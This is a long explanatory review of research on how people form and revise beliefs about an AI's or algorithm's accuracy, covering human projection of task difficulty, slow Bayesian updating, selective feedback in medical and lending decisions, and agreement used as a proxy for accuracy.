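Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. It makes sense when the subject is a person. Suppose a strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 20%. A failure on an easy problem is then ten times as likely from the weak student (20% against 2%), but a failure on a hard problem is only twice as likely (80% against 40%). Success on a hard problem is three times as likely from the strong student, while success on an easy one is hardly informative. Failures on easy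 problems and successes on hard ones should therefore change a teacher's opinion most. For an AI that fails as often on easy problems as on hard ones, this reasoning gives the wrong likelihood ratios.

In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice school mathematics problems from an international test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly and failed about a fifth at every level of difficulty.

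The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. People expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Their expectations fell by about a third of a percentage point for each point of difficulty, half as fast as expectations for a person. However, among the most optimistic tenth of those judging a person, expectations fell at nearly the same rate as for ChatGPT, so people may have treated ChatGPT much like a person who is good at maths.

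To test how people updated, Dreyfuss and Raux showed them one success or failure on a different problem and asked for a new estimate. The participants responded as if they were judging a student. A success raised their estimate by about 13 points more when the share of people who got the problem wrong was 80 percentage points higher. The pattern was weaker for failures, with a difference of about five or six points by a similar calculation.

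### When one success seems to prove everything

An evaluator who projects human difficulty onto an AI assumes that it has a single level of ability, and therefore that if it beats people at hard tasks, it must also beat them at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who fully projects in this way can only settle on using AI for both kinds of task or for neither, even when it would be best to use it for just one. If the technology gradually improves, such a person will adopt it too late and then use it too widely.

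In an experiment on this prediction, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, half on easy problems and half on hard ones. After each choice, they saw whether the one they had picked succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, for each kind of problem, participants chose whether people or the AI should solve ten more. The best choice was to assign the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything.

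For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. For the other 58, it was a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black box group. Fewer participants made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

Participants may have made some of these mistakes because they had too little evidence. Someone would need to watch the AI attempt about 100 easy problems to tell reliably that it solves only 66% of them, even if they already knew that people solve 78%. Participants had 30 at most. But a lack of evidence cannot easily explain why Morgan did worse than the black box, because both groups had the same opportunity to learn. The human features also raised people's initial expectations, but the difference remained after Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for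 that.

The benefit of removing the human features is less certain. In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer participants chose the AI for everything when it was a black box, but the share who made the best choice did not rise. Many seem to have misjudged which problems people find hard, so the researchers labelled the two kinds of problem "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

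People also judge an AI by whether its mistakes look human. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or a recommendation for baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake. The researchers paired failures that other parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable, and showed each participant either the more reasonable or the less reasonable ones. The less reasonable failures lowered expectations of the chatbot by 80% more than the others did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other parents. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so the strange mistakes led some parents to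 reject a good source of advice.

People can expect a machine to use evidence differently from a human before they have seen it decide a case. In *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, English, Denison and Friedman (2022) asked people to predict how human and computer judges would decide legal cases on limited evidence. In the first four of their six experiments, participants expected the computer to be more likely than the human to find the defendant guilty, whether the evidence was a witness's testimony or a general statistic.

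### From one question to another

A task's difficulty is only one guide to what else an AI can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 pairs of initial and revised estimates, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

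For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. These judgments were regular enough for a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably change people's opinion of an AI's knowledge of metabolism, but that a right answer about a television comedy would probably not change their opinion of its arithmetic. It also predicted that people would update more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

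This way of generalising can make a better AI less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler, single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with single-variable ones too, and get wrong answers to questions they would not have asked the first model.

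To look for this problem in real models, the researchers scored eight models from 0 to 1 on how well their answers matched the predicted beliefs. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for users who would rely on a model when they were at least 50% sure of its answer, but worst (0.379) for users who needed to be 99% sure, where misplaced trust counts far more heavily. However, the best score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392, and the beliefs came from a statistical model of the survey answers, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 was more misleading than smaller models.

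Both studies tested models that are now old, and today's leading models make few mistakes on school mathematics. In some other areas, how hard people find a task may also be a better guide to how well AI will do it. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that people and AI reason about content moderation in closely similar ways, and projection should mislead people less where that is true.

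Better models are also harder to learn about from experience. By the same formula, it takes more than 400 cases to tell a model that is right 99% of the time from a standard of 97%. The model would make only about four mistakes in those cases, so a user's opinion of it could depend heavily on whether they looked like mistakes a person would make.

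## How fast do opinions of an algorithm change when its results are visible?

Outside the laboratory, people often learn the true outcome of a case late or never. Experiments can solve this problem by showing people after every decision whether the algorithm was right. If opinions still change slowly, missing feedback cannot fully explain slow learning outside the laboratory.

### Averaging an old opinion with new results

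Bayes' rule has a simple form for learning a success rate. It treats the evaluator's prior as if it came from a number of earlier results, S, and averages these with the results the evaluator has now seen:

new estimate = (S × prior + number of successes) / (S + number of results)

Suppose a doctor expects a new program to be right 60% of the time, and holds this opinion as firmly as if the program had been right in six of ten earlier cases. If it gets nine of the next ten patients right, the total is 15 successes in 20, and the doctor's estimate should rise to 75%. The estimate should rise to 85% if the initial opinion was held as firmly as if based on only two cases, and to only 63% if on 100. This calculation assumes that the program's success rate stays the same, so the order of the results makes no difference.

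A researcher can find S by asking the doctor what their estimate would be after one more success and after one more error, since S cannot be worked out from the 60% alone. If the prior is worth ten cases (S = 10), a success would raise the estimate to 7/11, or 64%, and an error would lower it to 6/11, or 55%. The gap between the two answers is 1/(S + 1), so a firmer opinion gives a smaller gap.

### Half the expected change

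Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people with this benchmark. In their experiment, 240 American adults used a simulated AI assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

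Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. Either way, they then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right in the next round. Before each task, they had also said what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer, which gave the researchers a value of S for each person and task.

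People's reported beliefs moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the formula prescribes. The ratio of reported to prescribed change was 0.52 when the researchers kept only the most coherent answers to the hypothetical questions, and between 0.47 and 0.49 in other versions of the analysis.

People changed their minds less than they had said they would. Firmly held opinions cannot easily explain this, because the benchmark already allows for how firm each person said their opinion was. The hypothetical questions may partly explain it. Someone asked to imagine a mistake may name a larger change than they would make during a task, which would set the benchmark too high. Many of the answers were also unusable, and under the strictest checks the researchers could calculate S for fewer than half of the 720 combinations of person and task.

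### Reports that did not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026), a reanalysis of these data by the same researchers, found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change from one round to the next. People moved 0.49 points for each point the benchmark moved across all rounds, but 0.95 points across the rounds in which their report changed. The 0.49 average therefore combines many zeros with a smaller number of much larger changes, and does not mean that the typical participant made half of the correct change each time.

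This doesn't prove that people are nearly Bayesian whenever they update, because selecting only the rounds in which a report moved leaves out the small updates and can make a slow learner look fast. Suppose someone starts at 60% and updates exactly half as much as the benchmark, but rounds each report to the nearest multiple of five. The AI is right five times in a row, and the benchmark calls for a rise of four points each time. The person's belief rises two points each time, but their report moves in only two of the five rounds, by five points each. In those two rounds, they seem to update more than the benchmark.

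| | After 1 success | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private belief | 62% | 64% | 66% | 68% | 70% |
| Reported belief | 60% | 65% | 65% | 70% | 70% |

Over the five rounds, the report rises by 10 points and the benchmark by 20, which gives the correct ratio of 0.5. In the two rounds where the report changes, it rises by 10 points while the benchmark rises by 8, a ratio of 1.25. A researcher who looked only at those two rounds would conclude that this person overreacts. In the other three rounds, the report stays the same despite a real change of two points.

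Rounding cannot explain all of the unmoved reports, though. Some participants never changed their estimates within any of the three tasks, even though they were about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy on average, which is too large an error to put down to rounding. The other participants reduced their average error from about 31 points to 21. The results that the two groups saw were equally far from their beliefs, so both had just as much reason to update. The participants who never changed their estimates either learned almost nothing or did not report what they had learned.

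Participants may well have changed their opinions without reporting it. They gave four ratings after every round, or 120 in all, and some may have grown tired of moving sliders. Ratings changed in about 37% of the first three rounds of a task and in 29–33% of later ones. Fatigue would produce such a decline, but so would Bayesian updating combined with rounding, because each new result shifts the average less as results accumulate, and rounding hides small shifts.

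The gap between a person's belief and the algorithm's latest result was the clearest predictor of whether they would change their reported estimate. Neither a general tendency to trust automation nor knowledge of AI predicted whose estimates would stay the same. "No updating" best described 42 participants in all three tasks and another 73 in only one or two, so the lack of updating was not simply due to some people being stubborn.

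### Do errors weigh more than successes?

Trust often falls further after an error than it rises after a success. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports this pattern, as do earlier studies in which an automated system failed only once or twice among 20 successes.

Such a difference can arise without bias. Suppose an evaluator believes that an algorithm is right 90% of the time and gives this belief as much weight as ten observed results. A success raises the estimate to 10/11, or 90.9%, while an error lowers it to 9/11, or 81.8%. The fall is nine times as large as the rise, even though the evaluator is perfectly Bayesian. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, the many small rises and the few large falls will cancel out on average. If the evaluator instead expects the algorithm to be right only 30% of the time, a success should change the estimate more than an error. This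 also applies to the algorithm aversion experiments of 2015, where people began with high expectations of the model.

A test for bias therefore has to account for how surprising each result was. *Learning to Trust* does this with a learning rate that multiplies the gap between what a person expected and what happened. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants saw an AI's answer to a question about coloured dots and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. As described earlier, baseline trust changed faster after errors when the AI was overconfident. The pattern reversed when the AI was underconfident, with a learning rate of 0.51 after a right answer and 0.14 after a wrong one. People gave more weight to whichever result showed that the AI's stated confidence was misleading.

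These participants also learned quickly. With an overconfident, underconfident or accurately confident AI, they correctly judged 55–62% of its answers in the first ten rounds and 86–88% in the last ten. The signal was easy to learn from, since an ideal observer could have reached 97%. Learning was much harder when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Participants' accuracy then rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds. People seem to find it much easier to discount an AI's confidence than to learn that it means the opposite.

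Data from the three-task experiment weakly suggest that the AI's errors affect opinions beyond the surprise they cause. After allowing for surprise, Biswas and colleagues found that the odds of people changing their report were 12% lower when the AI had been right. A rule with separate learning rates for good and bad news was also the best fit for 26% of the ten-round sequences, more than any other rule that allowed people to update. But when the researchers simulated people who followed this rule, their method identified it only 40% of the time.

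### Stricter with the algorithm than with oneself

When people can see every result, they learn how well they have done as well as how well the algorithm has. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, studied reactions to both in a game of rock-paper-scissors. In a university laboratory, 88 participants played 50 rounds with an algorithm's advice against people who had none. They made a provisional choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, which was based on patterns in the opponent's play, and then kept their choice or switched. After each round, they could work out how both moves would have done.

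Players who consistently followed the advice did modestly better, raising their chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cutting their chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. Yet participants rejected half of the advice that contradicted their first choice, and on average scored almost exactly what they would have got from drawing every round. They also did not come to rely on the advice more over time, rejecting 49.0% of contradictory advice in the first 25 rounds and 51.3% in the last 25. This does not necessarily show poor learning, because a player would need almost 900 rounds to reliably tell a 35.2% chance of winning from a 30.8% chance.

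How people responded to single rounds is more revealing. The table shows how often they rejected advice in the next round.

| Result of the round | After following the advice | After rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 21.1% | 55.2% |
| Draw | 28.1% | 56.3% |
| Loss | 33.4% | 38.9% |

After following the advice, people became more likely to reject it as their results got worse. After rejecting it, they treated a draw as if it were a win, although a draw should have been less encouraging because the recommended move might have won. People who rejected contradictory advice and lost were still more likely to reject the next advice, unless they saw that the algorithm's move would have won. These patterns held in comparisons between rounds played by the same person, so they do not just reflect a difference between trusting and distrustful people.

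Over longer stretches, the algorithm's errors did not clearly affect people more than its successes. People who saw it recommend more winning moves in the first five rounds rejected its advice less often afterwards, with a correlation of −0.29. The correlation for losing moves was 0.14, which could be chance. After 20 rounds, the two correlations were about equally strong, at −0.26 and 0.31. How well people's own first choices did in the early rounds was not clearly related to how often they later rejected advice.

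Part of this may be specific to the game. When participants played against a copy of the algorithm instead of a person, they rejected 43.9% of its advice instead of 35.2% (counting advice that agreed with them), and losing after following it no longer made them more likely to reject it next time. They may have reasoned that the advice gave them no advantage over an opponent of equal strength.

### The same results from an AI, a person or a die

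People may draw different conclusions from the same results depending on where they think the results came from. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 810, after excluding the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 records, each listing eight results as successes or failures, and decided after each record whether to count on the next result being a success. Three groups saw the same records but were told they came from different sources: AI models predicting whether share prices would rise or fall, people making the same predictions, or dice rolls that had to beat a hidden number.

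The researchers measured how strongly people responded by comparing each record with its mirror image, in which successes and failures were swapped. People were 61 percentage points more likely to rely on a human forecaster when the record had mostly successes than when it had mostly failures. The difference was 56 points for an AI and 30 points for dice.

Herold and colleagues conclude that people treat AI as something between a person and a die. The difference between AI and dice is clear, but the evidence for a difference between AI and humans is mixed. In a simple comparison of the two groups, the difference could easily be due to chance, while in a regression on all the answers it was highly significant. The regression accounts for differences in how optimistic people are, but not in how strongly they respond to successes, so it may overstate the certainty of the result.

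People had a good reason to respond to the dice records, even though a die has no skill. The hidden number stayed the same throughout a record, so past rolls were evidence about it. If every number from one to six is equally likely, six successes in eight imply about a 70% chance of another. The same record may be much weaker evidence about a share-price forecaster, who may be close to guessing. Yet people responded least to the dice. The experiment can't show how far their beliefs moved, because people should count on success whether they think it is 52% or 90% likely.

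The order of the results made little difference to people's expectations of AI and human forecasters, as the averaging formula implies. With dice, people were 14 points less likely to count on a success when the successes had come late in the record. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of luck makes the opposite result due.

Jones and colleagues found a larger difference between AI and human advisers. In their fourth experiment, people who could discuss a question with an adviser and then saw the right answer relied on chatbots 83% of the time and on other people 65% of the time. A record of correct advice also increased reliance on chatbots more than on people. But the advisers argued their case in their own words, so people may have relied more on the chatbots because they argued better. Herold and colleagues changed only the description of the source, so their experiment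 is a better test of whether people learn differently about AI than about other people.

### Carrying an opinion to the next task

People often use one AI system for many kinds of work, so they must also judge whether its results on one task are evidence of how well it will do on another. In the three-task experiment, participants who ended one task with a belief ten points higher tended to start the next with a belief three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error, because a rational user should start afresh on an unrelated task.

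That standard seems too strict. If assistants that plan trips well also tend to answer questions well, some carry-over is reasonable, and participants couldn't know how closely the two abilities are related. Part of the link may also come from lasting differences between people. Those who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation started each task with beliefs that were about eight points higher. Because beliefs changed so little, these people would also tend to finish each task with higher beliefs.

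There is better evidence that the results themselves affected beliefs on the next task. The order of the tasks was random, and the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted people's initial beliefs on the next. This link disappeared once the analysis included people's own last estimate, as we would expect if results affect the next task by changing people's opinion of the AI.

Other research suggests that people form a single opinion of an AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. This assumption is more accurate for people. In a small test with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that participants who had seen one answer were better at judging whether a human would get another question right than whether a language model would.

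### Does a changed opinion change decisions?

Participants in the three-task experiment let the AI answer more often when they had a higher opinion of it. A ten-point increase in that belief was associated with 17–20% higher odds of handing over the question, so someone who would have handed over half of the questions would instead hand over about 54%. Participants handed over questions less often when they were more confident in their own ability. These figures do not prove that beliefs cause reliance, because the experiment did not change beliefs separately from everything else that participants saw. If beliefs do cause reliance, a belief that moves only half as far as it should will have a small effect on the next decision.

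Herold and colleagues arranged the results so that typical answers were mostly right for a random half of the participants and mostly wrong for the other half. After the 24 records, they told participants how many of their answers had been right and let them choose whether the final record would come from an AI or a person. In the group that had seen AI records, 65% stayed with AI after good feedback and 47% after bad. In the group that had seen human records, 25% stayed with humans after good feedback and 12% after bad. The effect of feedback was similar for the two sources. Among those who had seen only dice, about four-fifths chose AI. Most people chose AI in every group except the one that had seen AI records and received bad feedback.

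People's reliance on an algorithm can change faster when its results are more extreme. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, after four conversations with feedback, people followed the reliably correct chatbots far more often than the reliably wrong ones.

When the results are more mixed, slow updating can long delay a good decision. Suppose a doctor is right for 70% of patients and should rely on a program once it seems more accurate than that. The program is right 90% of the time, but the doctor initially estimates 60% and gives that estimate the weight of ten cases. On average, a Bayesian doctor's estimate reaches 70% after five cases. A doctor who counts each result as half a result reaches 70% after ten. A doctor who makes only half of each Bayesian change needs 20 cases and will never rate the program above 75%. After ten cases, the two slower doctors would be at 70% and 67.5%.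 Tasks of ten rounds are too short to tell them apart, so the experiment leaves open whether people who learn at half speed ever arrive at the algorithm's true accuracy.

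## What happens to learning when outcomes are seen for only some decisions?

In the experiments with visible results, people saw the right answer whatever they decided. In many jobs, feedback is selective, meaning that the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have come to court, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A doctor who orders a biopsy soon knows whether the patient has cancer, but may hear nothing more about a patient who goes home without one. Researchers who train or test algorithms on records with these gaps call the missing outcomes the selective labels problem.

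Which mistakes stay hidden depends on the job. A judge who overrides a "high risk" flag and releases the defendant will find out whether the flag was right, but a judge who detains someone the tool rated low risk will not. The reverse is true for doctors, who learn the outcome when they test an unflagged patient but not when they ignore a flag.

### One hundred patients

Suppose an algorithm flags 20 of 100 patients as ill. The doctor tests 12 of the 20 flagged patients and 5 of the other 80.

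| | Patients | Actually ill | What the doctor finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and tested | 12 | 8 | 8 correct flags, 4 false alarms |
| Flagged, not tested | 8 | 4 | Nothing |
| Not flagged, tested | 5 | 2 | 2 missed illnesses, 3 correct clearances |
| Not flagged, not tested | 75 | 2 | Nothing |

The algorithm classifies 88 of the 100 patients correctly, but only 11 (65%) of the 17 whose results the doctor sees. Most of the difference comes from 73 healthy patients whom the algorithm correctly did not flag and nobody tested.

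The eight flags that the doctor ignored matter most for deciding whether to trust the doctor or the algorithm. Four of those patients were ill, but the doctor never learns this, so the algorithm gets no credit for catching them. The doctor does learn about the two illnesses that the algorithm missed. Among the ill patients they disagreed on, the doctor therefore sees two cases where the algorithm was wrong and none where it was right, although it was right in four.

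Missing results can make an algorithm look better or worse than it is. Of the flags the doctor followed, 67% were correct, compared with 60% of all flags, because the doctor was fairly good at choosing which to follow. The algorithm also seems to detect 80% of ill patients (8 of 10), when it really detects 75% (12 of 16). But it seems to flag 57% of healthy patients (4 of 7), when the true figure is about 10% (8 of 84).

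### A doctor who learns only from biopsies

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) used a mathematical model to study whether a doctor in this position can ever find out if a program is the better judge. The paper appeared online that year and in print in January 2026.

The doctor judges whether each patient is ill or healthy and sees the program's judgment. The doctor combines the two using Bayes' rule, giving the program more weight the more likely it is to be the better judge. If the probability of illness reaches a threshold, the doctor orders a biopsy. The result shows whether the program was right, and the doctor revises their belief about the program. Without a biopsy, that belief stays the same.

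The doctor considers only two possibilities, that the program is better than they are or that it is worse. Suppose the doctor diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, whether they are ill or healthy. The program diagnoses 90% correctly if it is better and 70% if it is worse, and its mistakes are independent of the doctor's. After each biopsy, the doctor updates the log odds that the program is better by adding the log likelihood ratio of the program's answer. A right answer adds log(0.9/0.7), or 0.25, and a wrong one adds log(0.1/0.3), or −1.10.

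Suppose also that 20% of patients are ill and that missing an illness is three times as bad as a needless biopsy, so a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of illness is above 25%. The doctor's belief about the program then determines who gets a biopsy, and therefore what the doctor can learn next.

| Belief that the program is better | Who gets a biopsy | Average change in log odds per 100 patients, if it is better | If it is worse |
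|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | Patients the doctor suspects | +3.7 | −4.9 |
| 25% to 71% | Patients whom both suspect | +1.9 | −2.5 |
| Above 71% | Patients the program flags | −4.3 | −22.8 |

If the program is worse, the doctor's belief that it is better falls whatever its current level, and the doctor ends up correctly certain that the program is worse. If the program is better, the belief rises until it passes 71% and then tends to fall again.

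### When learning succeeds

De Véricourt and Gurkan begin their proofs with two simpler doctors. One always relies on their own judgment but notes the program's prediction for each patient they biopsy. This doctor always learns the truth eventually, because they biopsy some patients the program cleared as well as some it flagged.

The other doctor always obeys the program, and so sees outcomes only for the patients it flags. With the accuracies above, this doctor correctly judges whether the program is better or worse if between 33% and 65% of patients are ill. If fewer are ill, the doctor concludes that the program is worse, and if more are ill, that it is better, regardless of which is true.

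The doctor in the full model moves between these two ways of working, and can inherit the second doctor's problem.

| Share of patients who are ill | If the program is better | If the program is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | The doctor hesitates for ever | The doctor learns the truth |
| 33% to 65% | The doctor learns the truth | The doctor learns the truth |
| Above 65% | The doctor learns the truth | The doctor may become certain that it is better |

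### Hesitating for ever

A doctor who has come to trust a program that really is better sees 100 patients, 20 of them ill. The program flags 18 of the ill patients and 8 of the healthy ones. The correct flags add 4.5 (18 × 0.25) to the doctor's log odds that the program is better, and the false alarms subtract 8.8 (8 × 1.10). Correctly clearing the other 72 healthy patients would have added about 18, but nobody biopsies them, so the doctor loses trust in the program even though it performs as a good program should.

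Once the doctor's belief in the algorithm drops below 71%, they biopsy only patients whom both they and the algorithm suspect. They no longer see most of the algorithm's false alarms, so their trust recovers. The cycle then repeats, and the doctor's belief never settles, however many patients they see.

The general condition compares the two sums. Hesitation is permanent if, for a doctor who follows the better program,

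share ill × detection rate × gain from a correct flag ≤ share healthy × false alarm rate × loss from a false alarm

With these accuracies, the two sides are equal when 33% of patients are ill. Many diseases doctors test for are less common than that among their patients.

While the doctor waits for both to agree, they find about 14 of every 20 ill patients, compared with 18 if they followed the program. They also order about six fewer needless biopsies, but this doesn't make up for the missed illnesses, because the doctor considers each one three times as bad as a needless biopsy.

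### Becoming certain of the wrong thing

The opposite failure can occur only where most cases call for action, as in lending. Suppose 80% of applicants would repay, and a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, so lending is worthwhile if the chance of repayment is at least 75%. The two accuracy levels are the same as in the doctor example above, but here the program is less accurate than the lender.

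A lender who is more than 71% sure that the program is better grants a loan whenever it recommends one. Of 100 applicants, the program approves 56 who repay and 6 who default. The repayments add about 14.1 to the log odds that the program is better, and the defaults subtract 6.6, so the lender grows more confident. The program also rejects 38 people, 24 of whom would have repaid. Those mistakes would have lowered the log odds by about 26, but no one sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

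By a standard bound for random walks, a lender who starts out 90% sure has at least a 74% chance of never dropping below 71%, and so of becoming permanently certain of something false. A lender who starts out doubtful is much less likely to end up there, because they use their own judgment, lend to people the program would have rejected, and see most of them repay.

Learning can also fail when a program should supplement the doctor's judgment instead of replacing it. Suppose the doctor doesn't know whether the program flags patients readily or sparingly. If it flags readily, the doctor should biopsy only flagged patients who also seem ill to the doctor. If it flags sparingly, either a flag or the doctor's own suspicion is enough. A doctor who believes the program flags readily will therefore biopsy only flagged patients. Because a program that flags readily is more likely to flag any patient,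 ill or healthy, each biopsy strengthens that belief, whatever it finds. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the program actually flags sparingly, the doctor may still settle on the belief that it flags readily, and is certain to do so if the illness is rare enough.

### What mistrust does

In this model, a doctor who initially mistrusts a better program can still come to recognise that it is better. A doctor who starts out only 1% sure of this relies on their own judgment, but still sees how the program did on the patients they biopsy. In the example, it takes roughly 95 patients, about 30 of whom get a biopsy, before the doctor is 25% sure and the program starts to influence their decisions. A doctor who stops looking at the predictions learns nothing more about the program.

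Mistrust does more damage when it distorts how the doctor counts mistakes. If the doctor gives each of the program's errors more than about twice its proper weight, they will end up certain that the better program is worse. The same bias can protect the lender. If the lender counts each error 2.2 times, they will always reject the worse program eventually, but they may also permanently reject a better one.

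ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, presented the model as an alternative explanation to algorithm aversion. The model proves that a doctor can keep overriding a good program without being biased against machines. It includes no data on real doctors, so it does not measure how often this happens.

### The assumption that matters most

The doctor in the model uses Bayes' rule after each biopsy but ignores patients who don't get one. An ideal Bayesian would also update on those patients, because they are informative even without a result.

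The doctor who trusts the program and follows it will clear the same patients it does, which is 58 of every 100 if the program is better and 46 if it is worse. Each patient whom both clear should multiply the odds that the program is better by 0.58/0.46, or 1.26. If the program is better, the 58 cleared patients in every 100 add 13.4 to the log odds, which outweighs the loss of 4.3 from the biopsies.

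In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, both failures disappear when the doctor makes full use of the untested patients, and the doctor always learns the truth. Partial use can also be enough to prevent permanent hesitation. In the biopsy example, a doctor avoids it by giving these patients about a third of their proper weight.

The model also simplifies by assuming that the doctor knows their own accuracy and how common the illness is, compares only two possible programs, and never orders a biopsy just to learn. But the most important question is whether real evaluators ignore untested cases, which experiments have studied.

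### Agreement in place of outcomes

The calculation with 58 and 46 patients uses agreement as a stand-in for accuracy. For a question with two possible answers, if a person is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, and their mistakes are independent, then:

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. To tell an 80% accurate adviser from a 60% standard, the person needs about 40 cases if they see the outcomes and about 300 if they can only count agreements. A person who is guessing will agree with every adviser half of the time, so they learn nothing about an adviser's accuracy by counting agreements.

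Giving more weight to the cases one feels sure about helps to tell the two advisers apart. Someone who is right on 90% of those cases will agree with one adviser on 74% of them and with the other on 58%, a gap of 16 points. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people do this. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes contained more dots and then heard recorded advice from four fictional advisers. Half of the volunteers heard a tone when their final answer was wrong. Volunteers could tell better advisers from worse ones with or without the tone.

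In that experiment, the advisers' mistakes were independent of the volunteers'. When later experiments made them correlated, volunteers trusted advisers differently without feedback than with it. People who judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them will overrate one that makes the same mistakes they do. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly. An independent program that also gets 80 right will agree with the doctor on 68. A program trained on the doctor's past diagnoses might agree on 90, of which 72 are right and 18 are wrong, and get only 2 of the other 10 right. It is less accurate, at 74%, but a doctor who judges by agreement will think it is much better.

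These advisers had human faces and voices, but the speed-dating experiments by Lu and Yin showed that people without feedback also rely more on an algorithm that has agreed with them. In the first experiment, every group's model was 70% accurate, yet people whose model agreed with them more often thought it more accurate and more competent. They also followed it more, whether it was right or wrong.

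The third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt confident about reduced people's later reliance on it only if their agreements had also been mostly on such cases. The analysis used only 308 of the 402 participants, because the groups had not agreed with the model equally often.

In a later test, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect, which they reported in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*. They asked 493 people to predict whether real defendants from Pennsylvania would be arrested again, and switched between two equally accurate models so that the algorithm agreed with a participant on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. Agreement had little effect on how much people relied on the algorithm afterwards. Without feedback, people relied on it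 somewhat more after five agreements than after one, but nine agreements brought no clear further increase.

The formula helps explain the difference. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt sure, whereas Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where people were right only 45% of the time. On such cases, agreement is almost no evidence of accuracy, so the participants were right not to rely on it. However, without feedback, those with more agreement became more confident in their own predictions without good reason, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale between one agreement and five.

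In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants couldn't judge an assistant by how often it agreed with them. In the first four conversations, every assistant supported two of the participant's answers and opposed two, and the participant had been right about exactly half of the questions. When participants got no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong all four times persuaded them on a fifth question 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had always been right. Participants did rate the reliable assistant as wrong less often, but that didn't affect whether they followed it.

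Evaluators without feedback can also turn to colleagues. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), second opinions from other people reduced reliance on an AI whether it was right or wrong, and reduced it more when those people disagreed with the AI. Colleagues trained the same way as the evaluator may share the evaluator's mistakes, in which case their opinions add little.

So people, unlike the doctor in the model, do not ignore unverified cases, which should make permanent hesitation less common than the model implies. But they use those cases crudely. Information that would end the ideal doctor's hesitation can mislead an evaluator who is overconfident or who shares an algorithm's errors.

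### When a correct warning prevents the outcome

Even people who see every outcome may be unable to tell how accurate a prediction was if their decisions change the outcomes. Suppose a hospital program flags patients who are likely to fall. Without precautions, 40% of the flagged patients would fall, compared with 10% of all patients. Nurses respond to each flag with extra checks and a low bed, which prevent three-quarters of these falls, so only 10 of every 100 flagged patients now fall.

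A nurse who counts the 90 flagged patients who did not fall as false alarms will conclude that the program is useless, since patients flagged at random would also have had a 10% risk of falling. But the warnings were right, and 30 patients avoided a fall because of them. If the precautions had prevented nine falls in ten, only 4% of flagged patients would have fallen, and they would have seemed to be at lower risk than the average patient.

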